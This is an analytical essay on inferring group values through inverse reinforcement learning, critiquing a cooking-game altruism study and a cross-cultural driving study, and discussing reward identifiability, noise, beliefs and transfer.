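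Other translations would have been just as reasonable. The cooking data had a feature for an onion in the chef's own hands, which matches "I have the resource" more literally than onions in a pot does. It also had a feature for an onion on the bridge, which could have become "I have just given something away". An agent with that reward would value the act of giving and might donate to a recipient who already had plenty. The agents in the test value the result of giving, so they have most reason to donate when the recipient has nothing. Players who like to give and players who want the other chef to have onions would both leave onions on the bridge, so the researchers had to choose between these translations themselves.

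The University of Washington's announcement omits this step and presents the second experiment as a test of whether the agents had learned "a general set of values for altruism". In the announcement, Rao predicts that the demonstrations "would scale as you increase the amount and variety" of data from a culture. More data from the same game would make the weight more precise, but an agent could not learn from it how to apply that weight to money. An agent might learn this from data on many different tasks, and the article lists learning general features as a direction for future research.

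### Why the higher weight leads to more donations

A simplified case, which is not from the article, makes the link between weights and donations clear. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, and the recipient will have money at the end of that step only if the agent donates. Donating then earns the agent *w*, but it may also cause the agent to run out. Running out costs it 2: the reward of 1 for having money, which it loses, and the penalty of 1. The agent gains from donating if

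*w* > 2 × (added risk of running out),

that is, if the added risk is less than half of *w*. For the White-trained agent the limit is 4 per cent, and for the Latino-trained agent it is 13.5 per cent. (The limits for the non-altruistic and fully altruistic agents are 0 and 50 per cent.) The Latino-trained agent will donate whenever the White-trained agent would, and also when the added risk is between 4 and 13.5 per cent.

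With the expenses in the main test, an agent with 4 or more units can donate one without risking running out in that step. With 3 units, donating adds a 20 per cent risk, because an expense of 2 would take everything the agent has left. With 2 units, it adds 80 per cent. None of these risks falls between 4 and 13.5 per cent, so the agents would behave identically if they looked only one step ahead. If the chance of a 2-unit expense is 10 per cent, as in one of the repeat tests, donating with 3 units adds a 10 per cent risk, so the Latino-trained agent would donate and the White-trained agent would not.

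The real agents look further ahead, and a unit donated now may leave them short just before the next payday. Over several steps, the added risk can take many values between these extremes, so there are more situations in which the two agents can act differently. A higher weight on the recipient still makes an agent accept more risk for the recipient's sake, so the weights nearly determined the order of the agents.

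How much the agents donate also depends on the penalty for running out, which the researchers set at 1 for every agent, regardless of either group's behaviour. In the one-step case, the limits would be 8 and 27 per cent without a penalty, and 0.8 and 2.7 per cent with a penalty of 9. The Latino-trained agent would still donate at least as often as the other, but the choice of penalty could make both look generous or stingy. The test therefore predicts which group will donate more, but gives little indication of how much either group will donate.

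### The missing comparison with people

No Latino or White participants played the donation task, so the test can show that a difference between the agents carried over, but not that it matches a difference between the two groups of people. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that future research check for a match. If there isn't one, they write, the AI is "culturally misaligned".

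People may not donate as the agents did, because the agents learned their weights in a game where generosity cost players no money. A generous player in the kitchen lost a few seconds and some points, but their pay stayed the same, whereas a person who donated real money would be poorer. The researchers suspect that the lack of a financial cost may have widened the gap between the groups, and that the gap could have been different if players had earned money for each soup.

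The researchers also cite an experiment by the anthropologist Lee Cronk, in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game. In this game, one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. The men played differently when Cronk presented the game in terms of a local tradition of gifts. An agent that learned one weight from either version would have misjudged the same men in the other version. This example shows that we can't assume people will behave consistently from one task to another.

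The missing experiment would not need to be very large. If the groups differed as much in donations as in the first round of the cooking game, relative to the spread among individuals, about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 360 per group. The donation task is simpler than the cooking game, though it would need some adapting for human players, since hardly anyone would want to make 100 decisions about single units of money.

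### Do rewards carry over better than copied actions?

Oliveira and colleagues prefer learning rewards to copying actions because a reward function can be used in any task with the same features, or more abstract versions of them. They add that people can inspect a reward function. In the donation task, for example, an administrator could see that an agent gives another person's resources a weight of 0.08 and ask whether that is appropriate. However, the network that produced the two weights in that task has 200 hidden units and is much harder to inspect than the weights themselves.

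*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a policy copied directly into a new environment can produce "quite meaningless behaviors".

But a slightly more sophisticated copying agent could take onions to the bridge as often as its group did, using ordinary route-finding software to get there in any kitchen. The group difference would then appear in all six layouts without any reward function. The same agent could donate money at the rate its group shared onions, which requires no more translation by hand than the researchers' own method did. Oliveira and colleagues report no copying agent in either test, so their results can't show that learning rewards works better than copying.

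The cleverer copy would still share just as often when the bridge was far away, and it would donate its last unit as readily as its tenth. An agent with a reward function can adjust to the circumstances, which is the best argument for the method. To find out whether it adjusts as people do, researchers would have to observe people in the new circumstances.

In simulations, where the true reward is known, researchers can compare the two approaches directly. Villin and colleagues created artificial worlds that shared the same situations, actions and rewards but differed in where each action led. They gave each method 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, then tested it in 1,000 new worlds. The scores show how far the method fell short of the expert in the worst of these, so lower is better. The two columns are for training worlds that all differed from each other to a similar degree, and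 for training worlds that differed unevenly:

| What the agent learned | Evenly varied worlds | Unevenly varied worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| A reward function, from one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions, from several worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| A reward function, from several worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| A reward function, from several worlds that the software chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

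A reward function learned in a single world did slightly worse than copied actions. Learned rewards did better when the demonstrations came from several worlds. In the evenly varied case, however, copied actions improved almost as much, so most of the improvement came from the variety. This fits the theory in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where a reward learned in one setting is guaranteed to work only in settings close to it, and only under certain conditions.

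The comparison may be a little unfair to the cooking study. Villin and colleagues identified each situation only by a label, so their software could not use similarities between situations. The cooking study's features, such as "onion on the bridge", mean the same in every kitchen, which should help a reward function carry over. But that advantage comes from the researchers' choice of features, and a copying agent could use them too.

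A second simulation, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025), is closer to the donation task. It also used a kitchen based on *Overcooked*, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. Each chef's total reward was their own reward plus the partner's reward multiplied by a level of altruism. The donation task combines the agent's and the recipient's money in the same way, with *w* as the level of altruism. All three chefs were selfish or slightly hostile. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards from their behaviour, built an AI partner, and set its altruism to levels that none of the chefs had shown.

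When the data covered all three pairs of chefs, the AI partner behaved almost exactly as it should at every level of altruism. The error in how well the other chef fared was 0.025, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data from a single pair, the error rose to 0.330. Copying actions gave an even larger error, 0.548, but came closer to the correct actions than using the rewards learned from a single pair (0.188 against 0.340). With an existing method that also learned from one pair, raising the AI's altruism setting did not make the other chef better off, and sometimes made things worse, because the method failed to separate what the chefs wanted for themselves from how they felt about each other.

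In Round 1 of the cooking study, all the players worked in the same kitchen, beside a bot that followed the same program for everyone. Their data therefore lack the variety in kitchens and partners that made learned rewards reliable in these simulations. At little extra cost, a new study could give each player several kitchens and several partners, some of whom need more help than others.

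## Can behaviour alone show what a group values?

Behaviour alone can't show what a group values, because it also depends on what people believe and how well they act on their values and beliefs. Two groups can therefore behave differently while wanting the same things. Even if nobody made mistakes or held false beliefs, many reward functions would produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out, which depends on what researchers assume and how many settings they observe.

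### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest ambiguity is that adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. If every moment of a game earned 5 extra points, the best way to play would stay the same, provided the game lasted equally long whatever the player did. Someone who always picks the best option would also make the same choices if all the rewards doubled. Neither change affects which outcomes the person prefers.

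Potential shaping causes more trouble. It moves reward from one moment to another, like an advance on wages that the agent receives on entering a situation and repays on leaving it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences, and give the general formula. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, then the reward

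*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (average of *h*(*s*′)) − *h*(*s*)

leads to the same behaviour. Here *s*′ is the next situation, and the average covers everything that might happen next. The discount factor γ is how much the next moment counts compared with the present one. The function *h* gives the size of the advance for each situation, and it can be anything at all.

Suppose a chef with an onion can walk left to the bridge or right to the stove, and then puts the onion down. Let γ be 1, and let the advance be 3 at the stove and 0 everywhere else:

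| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk left | 0 | 0 |
| Walk right | 0 | 3 |
| Put the onion on the bridge | 1 | 1 |
| Put the onion in the pot | 2 | −1 |
| **Total for sharing** | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for cooking** | 2 | 2 |

Under the cooking study's exponential rule, the chef shares 27 per cent of the time with either reward, so no amount of data from this kitchen can distinguish the two rewards. If the bridge and the stove swap places, a chef with the original reward still gets 1 for sharing and 2 for cooking, and still shares 27 per cent of the time. With the shaped reward, walking right still earns 3 but now leads to the bridge, so sharing earns a total of 4 and cooking −1, and the chef shares 99 per cent of the time.

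This example depends on a reward for the act of walking right. Much of the ambiguity disappears if researchers allow rewards only for situations, such as an onion being in the pot. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) notes that a single setting can then be enough, as long as the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. The agents in the cooking study had rewards of this kind. But the restriction assumes that nobody enjoys an act for its own sake.

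A perfect fit is also easy to get. Rawat and Rust point out that researchers can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often people take it, and the exponential rule then gives back exactly those frequencies. With this reward, every situation has the same long-run value, so the agent would not adjust when an action starts leading somewhere else. It would repeat the recorded frequencies in any new layout, as a copied policy would.

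Behaviour contains no information about the reward in situations people never reach, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms for a very general class of problems. For example, if there is no money in a kitchen, people's behaviour there can't show how much they value money.

### Comparing the rewards of two agents

These ambiguities affect any comparison between agents that learned from different groups. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a learned reward in a new environment. In its set-up, a learned reward has a definite size only after researchers choose a zero point, and it is measured in units of the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. Two groups may differ in how randomly they choose, so a reward of 2 for one group may not equal a reward of 2 for the other.

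Dividing one of an agent's rewards by another cancels the unit. The cooking study's weights of 0.27 and 0.08 are ratios of this kind, with the reward for onions in the agent's own pot set to 1. But division does not fix the zero point. If we add 1 to every reward, which need not change anyone's behaviour, the weights become 1.27/2 = 0.64 and 1.08/2 = 0.54. The first weight was more than three times the second, but is now less than a fifth larger. This problem would not arise if each weight measured how much reward a feature adds to an otherwise identical situation, but it is unclear whether the weights did.

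Economists often fix the zero point by assuming that they know the reward for one action, such as doing nothing. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong assumption can fit the data perfectly and still make wrong predictions about new circumstances. In a comparison of two groups, the assumption must hold for both. Suppose one group finds doing nothing more boring than the other does. If researchers set the reward for doing nothing to zero in both groups, the difference in boredom will distort their estimates of the other rewards, and may look like a difference in generosity.

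### When noise looks like generosity

With people who choose somewhat randomly, the scale of the rewards does affect behaviour, but it can't be separated from the randomness. In the one-choice game, let Δ be *S* − *C*, the reward for sharing minus the reward for cooking. Adding a constant β to the exponential rule gives

*P*(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they more reliably choose the option they prefer.

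Suppose two groups have the same preference, Δ = −1, so both would rather cook. The first group has β = 2.2 and shares 10 per cent of its onions. The second has β = 1.39 and shares 20 per cent, perhaps because its members are tired or new to video games and put more onions on the bridge by mistake. Only the product βΔ affects the choice, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show whether β or Δ differs between the groups. An algorithm that sets β = 1 for everyone would estimate their rewards as −2.2 and −1.39, and the second group would look more altruistic.

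A different choice could settle the matter. Suppose the researchers add a bonus for sharing that raises Δ by 2:

| What differs between the groups | Sharing without the bonus | Sharing with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (β = 2.2 and 1.39) | 10% and 20% | 90% and 80% |
| Generosity (Δ = −2.2 and −1.39, with β = 1) | 10% and 20% | 45% and 65% |

If the groups differ only in noise, the bonus reverses which group shares more, because the noisier group more often fails to choose the option that both now prefer. If they differ in generosity, the second group still shares more.

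Much of the theory of transfer leaves this problem out. Villin and colleagues, for example, prove their main results for demonstrators whose noise level is known. They also show that assuming the wrong noise level adds an error proportional to how far the demonstrators fall short of the best behaviour under the assumed model.

### When beliefs look like generosity

Now suppose that both groups have β = 1 and the same values. To everyone, giving up an onion costs 2.8, helping a real person is worth 2, and helping a computer program is worth nothing. If *q* is how likely a player thinks it is that the other chef is a real person, then

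Δ = 2*q* − 2.8.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the partner is real (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sharing | 10% | 20% |
| Sharing once everyone knows the partner is real | 31% | 31% |

The first group is more suspicious but no less generous. When the players meet their partner, *q* becomes 1 for everyone and the difference in sharing disappears. An agent that had learned a lower reward for sharing from the first group's behaviour would still share less than the other agent, and so would misrepresent that group.

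Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which is known as rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and in the cooking game it would be false for any player who thought the partner might be human, since the partner was always a bot. Researchers can also infer beliefs when they already know what people want. In an example from the survey, professional tennis players want to win, so their choice of where to serve shows how they rate their chances. Researchers studying values can't use this method, because they are still trying to find out what people want.

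Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows exactly how each works for its current patients, including how the results vary with blood pressure. It then has to treat new patients, who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs about cause and effect fit everything it has seen. From the equations in the example, these are the success rates it would expect among the new patients:

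| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

An observer who knows the AI's goal and all its past decisions still can't say which treatment it will choose. In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some choices, and this is more likely if the new circumstances were common in the old data. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent believes its decisions to be fair or harmful. They write about AI, but the argument applies to any agent that acts on its beliefs about cause and effect, including a person.

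### Preferences and mistakes

Both invented examples assume that people choose according to a particular formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without any such assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

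"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner (the process that turns a reward function into behaviour) could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. For example, at least three explanations fit a diner who always tips 20 per cent. She may want to tip that much and succeed, she may have no preferences and tip out of habit, or she may hate tipping and choose the worst option by her own standards every time.

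Potential shaping is a milder problem, because observing people in more settings can expose a shaped reward. More settings don't help with the diner who does the opposite of what she wants, since she could do so in every restaurant. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't solve the problem.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and the absurd explanations contain little else, so they are among the shortest. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and plans to avoid getting it, adds only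 a few symbols to the program.

A sensible explanation also has to describe the mistakes people make, which takes a lot of detail. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with examples like this one. The result about absurd explanations is proven, but the proof relies on a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

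Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from behaviour alone. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. But people from different cultures may share fewer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If researchers treat one group's sharing as kindness and the other's as a mistake, they have decided part of the answer before looking at the data.

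Chan and colleagues tested how much modest assumptions help, using simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness. In small random worlds, they calculated how strongly a short record of behaviour pointed to the true reward among 64 candidates. Treating a biased person's choices as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But in many cases an observer who knew the kind of bias and was wrong only about its strength did much better than one who assumed noise.

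Biases can even make preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave drivers one of four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake only if their reward gave speed a lot of weight. An observer who knew how far ahead the drivers planned could learn about half of the available information about the reward by watching the short-sighted drivers, and almost none by watching the others.

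This result is a good reason to think the project isn't hopeless, but it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the observer had to know the kind of bias in advance. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the result. However, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes proofs that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that in some tasks even a tiny error in the model can cause an almost unlimited error in the reward. Those are worst cases, whereas Chan and colleagues measured typical performance in particular simulated worlds. An approximate model of people's mistakes may therefore work well, but this isn't guaranteed.

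Some evidence also comes from real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The usual methods assume that people plan all the way to the end of a task. Kim and colleagues instead used a model that plans only a limited distance ahead, and that distance varies with the situation. In rounds not used for training, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 55 to 65 per cent for crossing and from 63 to 72 per cent for overtaking.

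The learned reward was consistent with the one from the usual method, which suggests the improvement came from a better description of how people plan. Better predictions don't prove the reward is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations would predict just as well. Measures of how far ahead people planned also correlated with how anxious and impulsive they said they were, so two groups that differ in anxiety could behave differently even if they want the same things.

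### When a learned reward carries over

If researchers make assumptions about noise, beliefs and planning, the main ambiguity left is potential shaping. Observing a second setting can remove it, because the true reward must fit the behaviour in every setting. In the kitchen where the bridge and stove swapped places, the shaped reward predicts that the chef will share 99 per cent of the time. Researchers who watched the chef there would see sharing 27 per cent of the time and reject the shaped reward.

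Rolland and colleagues work out exactly when two settings are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. In a world with *n* situations, there are 2*n* unknowns, one for the long-run value of each situation in each setting. A table of where every action leads in both settings has to provide 2*n* − 1 independent constraints (the table is a matrix that must have rank 2*n* − 1). The one remaining unknown is the harmless constant. In 100 trials with randomly generated worlds of 18 situations, the table provided the required 35 constraints every time.

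The theorem also assumes that the reward is the same in both settings. For real people, this means that moving to another kitchen must not change what they want.

Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many settings researchers use. This happens when part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does, like the wind, the stock market or the clock in a timed game. Players may enjoy the last ten seconds of a round more than the first ten, but nothing they do would show it. This gap is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent moving around a windy grid. After observing experts under four wind patterns, they could train an agent to act optimally under other patterns, although they had not fully identified the reward.

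They also prove, more generally, that rewards learned in two settings are certain to work in a third if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold even when the data can't single out one reward.

All these results assume perfect knowledge of how people behave in each setting. With limited observations, a setting can meet the mathematical condition and still be of little use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with an example that amounts to two rooms and two buttons. The experts earn a point for each moment they spend in the second room.

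- In the first setting, the next room is the first one with probability 75 per cent, whichever button an expert presses.
- In the second setting, that probability is 25 per cent, except that one of the buttons raises it very slightly when the expert is already in the first room.

The buttons have almost no effect, so the experts press them almost at random. A reward with its sign reversed, which subtracts a point for each moment in the second room, predicts the same behaviour in the first setting and nearly the same behaviour in the second setting. The buttons' small effect is still enough to meet Rolland and colleagues' condition.

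In a third setting, one button in the second room keeps the agent there and the other sends it away. With the example's noise and discount factor, an expert would choose to stay about 66 per cent of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward about 36 per cent. Data from the first two settings would therefore need to be extremely precise to show whether people like or dislike the second room.

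Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle that measures how different two settings are. The sets of rewards that fit each setting resemble two lines, with the true reward where they cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. By their formula, halving a small angle roughly quadruples the largest possible error in a new setting. The guarantee also weakens as people become more consistent, because someone who almost never picks the second-best option reveals little about how close it is to the best. This worst-case limit may be far too pessimistic. But when they simulated experts in different winds, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each, the learned rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the settings more different.

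Villin and colleagues (November 2026) divide the possible error in a new setting into two parts. One part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new setting but do not affect behaviour in any training setting, so no number of demonstrations can reduce it.

Hao and colleagues reduce the effect of the errors that remain. If researchers first estimate a reward and then treat it as fixed in a new task, any error in the estimate passes directly into the new behaviour. Estimating the reward and the new behaviour together removes most of this effect when the errors are small. Tests in a simulation of sepsis treatment confirmed this. The method requires data on where actions lead in the new task, but not on what people would choose there.

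### What a study of two groups would need

Comparing two groups' values is easier in one respect than measuring the values of either, because researchers don't need to know exactly how noisy people's choices are, what they believe or how they plan. They only need to show that the groups are alike in these respects, or measure how they differ. If the groups are alike, the gap between their log-odds of sharing in a game with one choice reflects a difference in preferences.

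To measure noise, researchers could record mistakes that have nothing to do with generosity, such as walking to the further of two identical onion stores. They could also offer the bonus for sharing and see whether the groups' ranking reverses. To check beliefs, they could introduce the players to their partner, or ask each player how likely it is that the partner is real. Asking takes less effort, but it may raise doubts in players who had none.

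The kitchens should differ in what each action leads to, not just in appearance. Including one where helping is impossible may even be useful. When Villin and colleagues' software could choose which mazes to show a simulated expert, it often picked ones with no route to any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the other places it could reach. Similarly, in a kitchen where players can see that the other chef cannot collect onions from the bridge, those who want the chef to have onions would stop leaving them there, but those who like the act of giving might continue.

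If each group's agent also predicts that group's behaviour in a kitchen left out of the training data, the learned rewards are good enough for similar kitchens, even if other rewards would explain the behaviour equally well.

No experiment of this kind can rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which people consistently do the opposite of what they want. Researchers have to assume that people don't behave like that, which seems safe for any group. It is less safe to assume that two groups make the same smaller mistakes, such as failing to plan ahead under time pressure, and those mistakes are the most likely to be misread as a difference in values.

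## What do driving records and preference data from other groups add?

The cooking study compared volunteers in one country playing a research game, while driving records capture the everyday behaviour of thousands of people. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings from Germany, China and the United States to test whether a self-driving car trained on one country's drivers could adapt to another's with little local data.

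The model probably did adapt, but it was fitted separately to each population, so the study doesn't show one group's values carrying over to a new task. The traffic also differs so much between the recordings that we can learn little about culture from them.

### A shared part and a local part

The model describes each moment of a drive with 12 numbers. Four give the car's speed and acceleration, forwards and sideways. The other eight give the time to collision in eight directions, which is roughly how long the car and its neighbour would take to meet at their current speeds. The model uses the last four moments to predict how the driver will accelerate, brake or steer next.

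It does this by giving each possible action *a* in a situation *s* a value that includes future rewards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ₁*w*₁ + ψ₂*w*₂ + … + ψ₁₂*w*₁₂.

Lu and colleagues use a neural network to produce the ψ numbers, which they call the "driving archetype" and regard as common to drivers everywhere. Each country has its own weights *w*, which they call its driving culture. In theory, each ψ is the expected future total of some feature of the drive, and its weight is the reward for one unit of that feature.

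Lu and colleagues set all 12 German weights to 1 and trained the network on the full German data. They then froze the network and adjusted only those 12 weights, using 1.33 per cent of the Chinese data or 2.2 per cent of the American data. If these percentages refer to distance, they amount to about 87 km of driving in China and 111 km in the United States. So little data can be enough because fitting 12 weights takes far fewer examples than training the network.

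The training minimises the gap between the model's acceleration and the driver's, as imitation learning does, although Lu and colleagues call it inverse reinforcement learning. It's also doubtful that the method separates what all drivers share from what is specific to German drivers. With all the weights at 1, the value of an action is the sum of the 12 ψ numbers, so the German data can determine the sum but not the individual numbers. If there were only two numbers and their sum was 4, the network might have learned 3 and 1, or 1 and 3, and both would fit German drivers equally well. Doubling the first weight for China would then give a value of 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. A Chinese weight therefore has no clear meaning as a measure of what Chinese drivers care about.

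The network carries over from Germany to the other countries, but the weights that are supposed to represent culture do not. Testing transfer in the sense used for the cooking agents would mean keeping the Chinese weights and applying them to a different task, such as driving through a village or parking. Lu and colleagues tested something closer to reproduction with very little data, which is useful to a carmaker entering a new market but doesn't show whether the weights work on a new task.

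### How well the adapted model did

Lu and colleagues compared the adapted model with the German model without any adjustment, and with a model trained only on local data. The local model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard neural network for sequences. The clearest results are the errors in time to collision, in seconds, on 100 randomly chosen cases:

| Model | China | United States |
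|---|---|---|
| German model, weights refitted | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| LSTM trained on 80% of the local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| LSTM trained on 30% of the local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The comparison with the unchanged German model is fair because the two models differ only in their weights. It shows that even a small local sample helped a lot on this measure.

The comparison with the LSTM is less fair. The refitted model had a different design and had also learned from 44,475 km of German driving, while the LSTM had no German data. The refitted model's advantage may come from the split between archetype and culture, or from having more data. A better test would be to train the LSTM on the German data and then fine-tune it on the same small local sample. Another would be to train Lu and colleagues' model from scratch on local data.

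Lane changes show a similar pattern. After refitting, 32 per cent of the model's drives in Chinese traffic and 29 per cent in American traffic included a lane change, close to the recorded figures. An LSTM trained on all the local data came within one percentage point of the refitted model, but when trained on only 5 per cent of that data, it changed lanes in 53 and 56 per cent of drives. The advertised saving of 98.67 per cent applies only to local data, since the method still needs a large dataset from elsewhere.

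Some of the other published error figures look wrong. In both China and the United States, the error for forward speed is identical to the error for forward acceleration, although the two are measured in different units. For speed in China, Lu and colleagues report an error of 0.004 metres per second after refitting, but the model's average speeds for slow, medium and fast drivers are off by 0.1 to 0.3. Refitting also didn't improve every measure. In the United States, the unchanged German model had a slightly smaller error in acceleration than the refitted one (0.40 against 0.46 metres per second squared).

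### Culture or congestion?

Lu and colleagues report that German drivers mostly travelled at 15 to 45 metres per second (54 to 162 km/h), while speeds in the other two countries were concentrated between 0 and 25 (up to 90 km/h). They present this as a difference between driving cultures. A simpler explanation is that the German recordings mostly show open roads and the others mostly show traffic jams:

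| | Germany | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | six motorway sites near Cologne | 11 stretches of expressway and main road in several cities | one motorway site in Los Angeles and one in Emeryville, near San Francisco |
| Time | 2017–2018, in the daytime | 2023 or earlier | two days in 2005, around rush hour |
| Traffic | mostly free-flowing | congested | building up to full congestion |
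| Average speed | 101 km/h | 29 km/h | 29 km/h |

The German data come from *The highD Dataset*, for which Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed traffic from a drone, always in sunny, windless weather. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which uses the same recordings to test automated driving in slow traffic, says they mainly show higher speeds and that data with more traffic jams would have suited this purpose better. Chaudhari, Treiber and Okhrin (2024) also find the recordings of limited use for studying drivers in congestion.

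By contrast, the Chinese recordings were collected to analyse congestion. According to DroneNR's *ZYT AD4CHE drone dataset* (2024), a company owned by the drone maker DJI made them for this purpose, on roads where cars travelled at 80 km/h at most. *PPTNet* (2025), a traffic prediction study, gives the cars' average speed as 29.25 km/h.

The American recordings were made as congestion built to its peak, according to the Federal Highway Administration's fact sheets. The cameras in Los Angeles ran from 7:50 to 8:35 on a June morning (*US Highway 101 Dataset*, 2007), and those in Emeryville ran for 45 minutes between 4:00 and 5:30 on an April afternoon (*Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset*, 2006). The speed limit was 105 km/h, but Krajewski and colleagues found no vehicle that averaged more than 75 km/h. By their figures, the American vehicles covered 5,071 km in 174 hours, an average of 29 km/h,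 almost exactly the Chinese average.

The two samples from heavy traffic have the same average speed, although they were recorded on different continents and years apart. The German sample differs from both as you would expect an open motorway to differ from a jam.

Congestion also complicates the labels Lu and colleagues give individual drivers. They sort drivers by speed and acceleration into three equal groups, labelled conservative, moderate and aggressive. The "conservative" group in China averaged 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 km/h. People driving that slowly on an expressway are probably stuck in traffic, which would slow them down whatever their temperament.

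The unchanged German model produced average speeds of 2.2, 6.5 and 15.4 metres per second for the three groups in China, where the recorded averages were 2.3, 6.7 and 15.1. The refitted model was barely closer, at 2.2, 6.6 and 15.4. A model trained only on German drivers can therefore produce Chinese speeds when it is given Chinese traffic, so the large difference in speed is not evidence of a difference in culture. The result doesn't prove that Germans would drive the same way in China, because the model's inputs include the car's current speed.

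Road design could explain other differences. The American sites had five or six lanes in each direction, and the German sites had two or three. Krajewski and colleagues counted 0.45 lane changes per vehicle in the American data and 0.10 in their own German data. They attribute the difference partly to Germany's lighter traffic and fewer lanes. Both American sites also included a slip road, where drivers have to change lanes to join the motorway.

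Among the three groups of drivers, average acceleration was 1.1 to 1.4 metres per second squared in the United States and 0.2 to 0.4 in China, at similar speeds. Americans may accelerate harder, but Krajewski and colleagues warn that the original American records contain impossible speeds and accelerations, caused by errors in tracking cars across several cameras. If such errors were still in the data that Lu and colleagues used, they could account for part of the gap.

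Lu and colleagues don't adjust for congestion when they compare the countries, and they exclude traffic rules, signs and road design from their study. The model's inputs do include the car's speed and the movements of nearby vehicles, so the weights are fitted to how people drive in a given situation. But the inputs leave out the number of lanes, the speed limit and any slip roads. The network was also trained on drivers who seldom met a jam, so the new weights may reflect how people drive in congestion rather than how people drive in China.

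Researchers could test this by refitting the weights to whatever slow traffic the German recordings contain. If the weights moved towards the Chinese ones, they would at least partly reflect congestion.

China and the United States make a better comparison, because their average speeds were the same. The most common times to collision were around 12 and 30 seconds in China, and 17 and 35 seconds in the United States. This may reflect a real difference in how closely people drive, but the measure is crude. Its formula ignores whether two cars are approaching each other, so even a car that is pulling away gets a time to collision. The data also come from different roads and years.

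### Finding groups instead of assigning them

Lu and colleagues grouped people by country, and the cooking study grouped them by ethnic label. Researchers can also have an algorithm group people who make similar choices, and only afterwards examine who is in each group. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* because they think a society has several value systems, which a single average would misrepresent.

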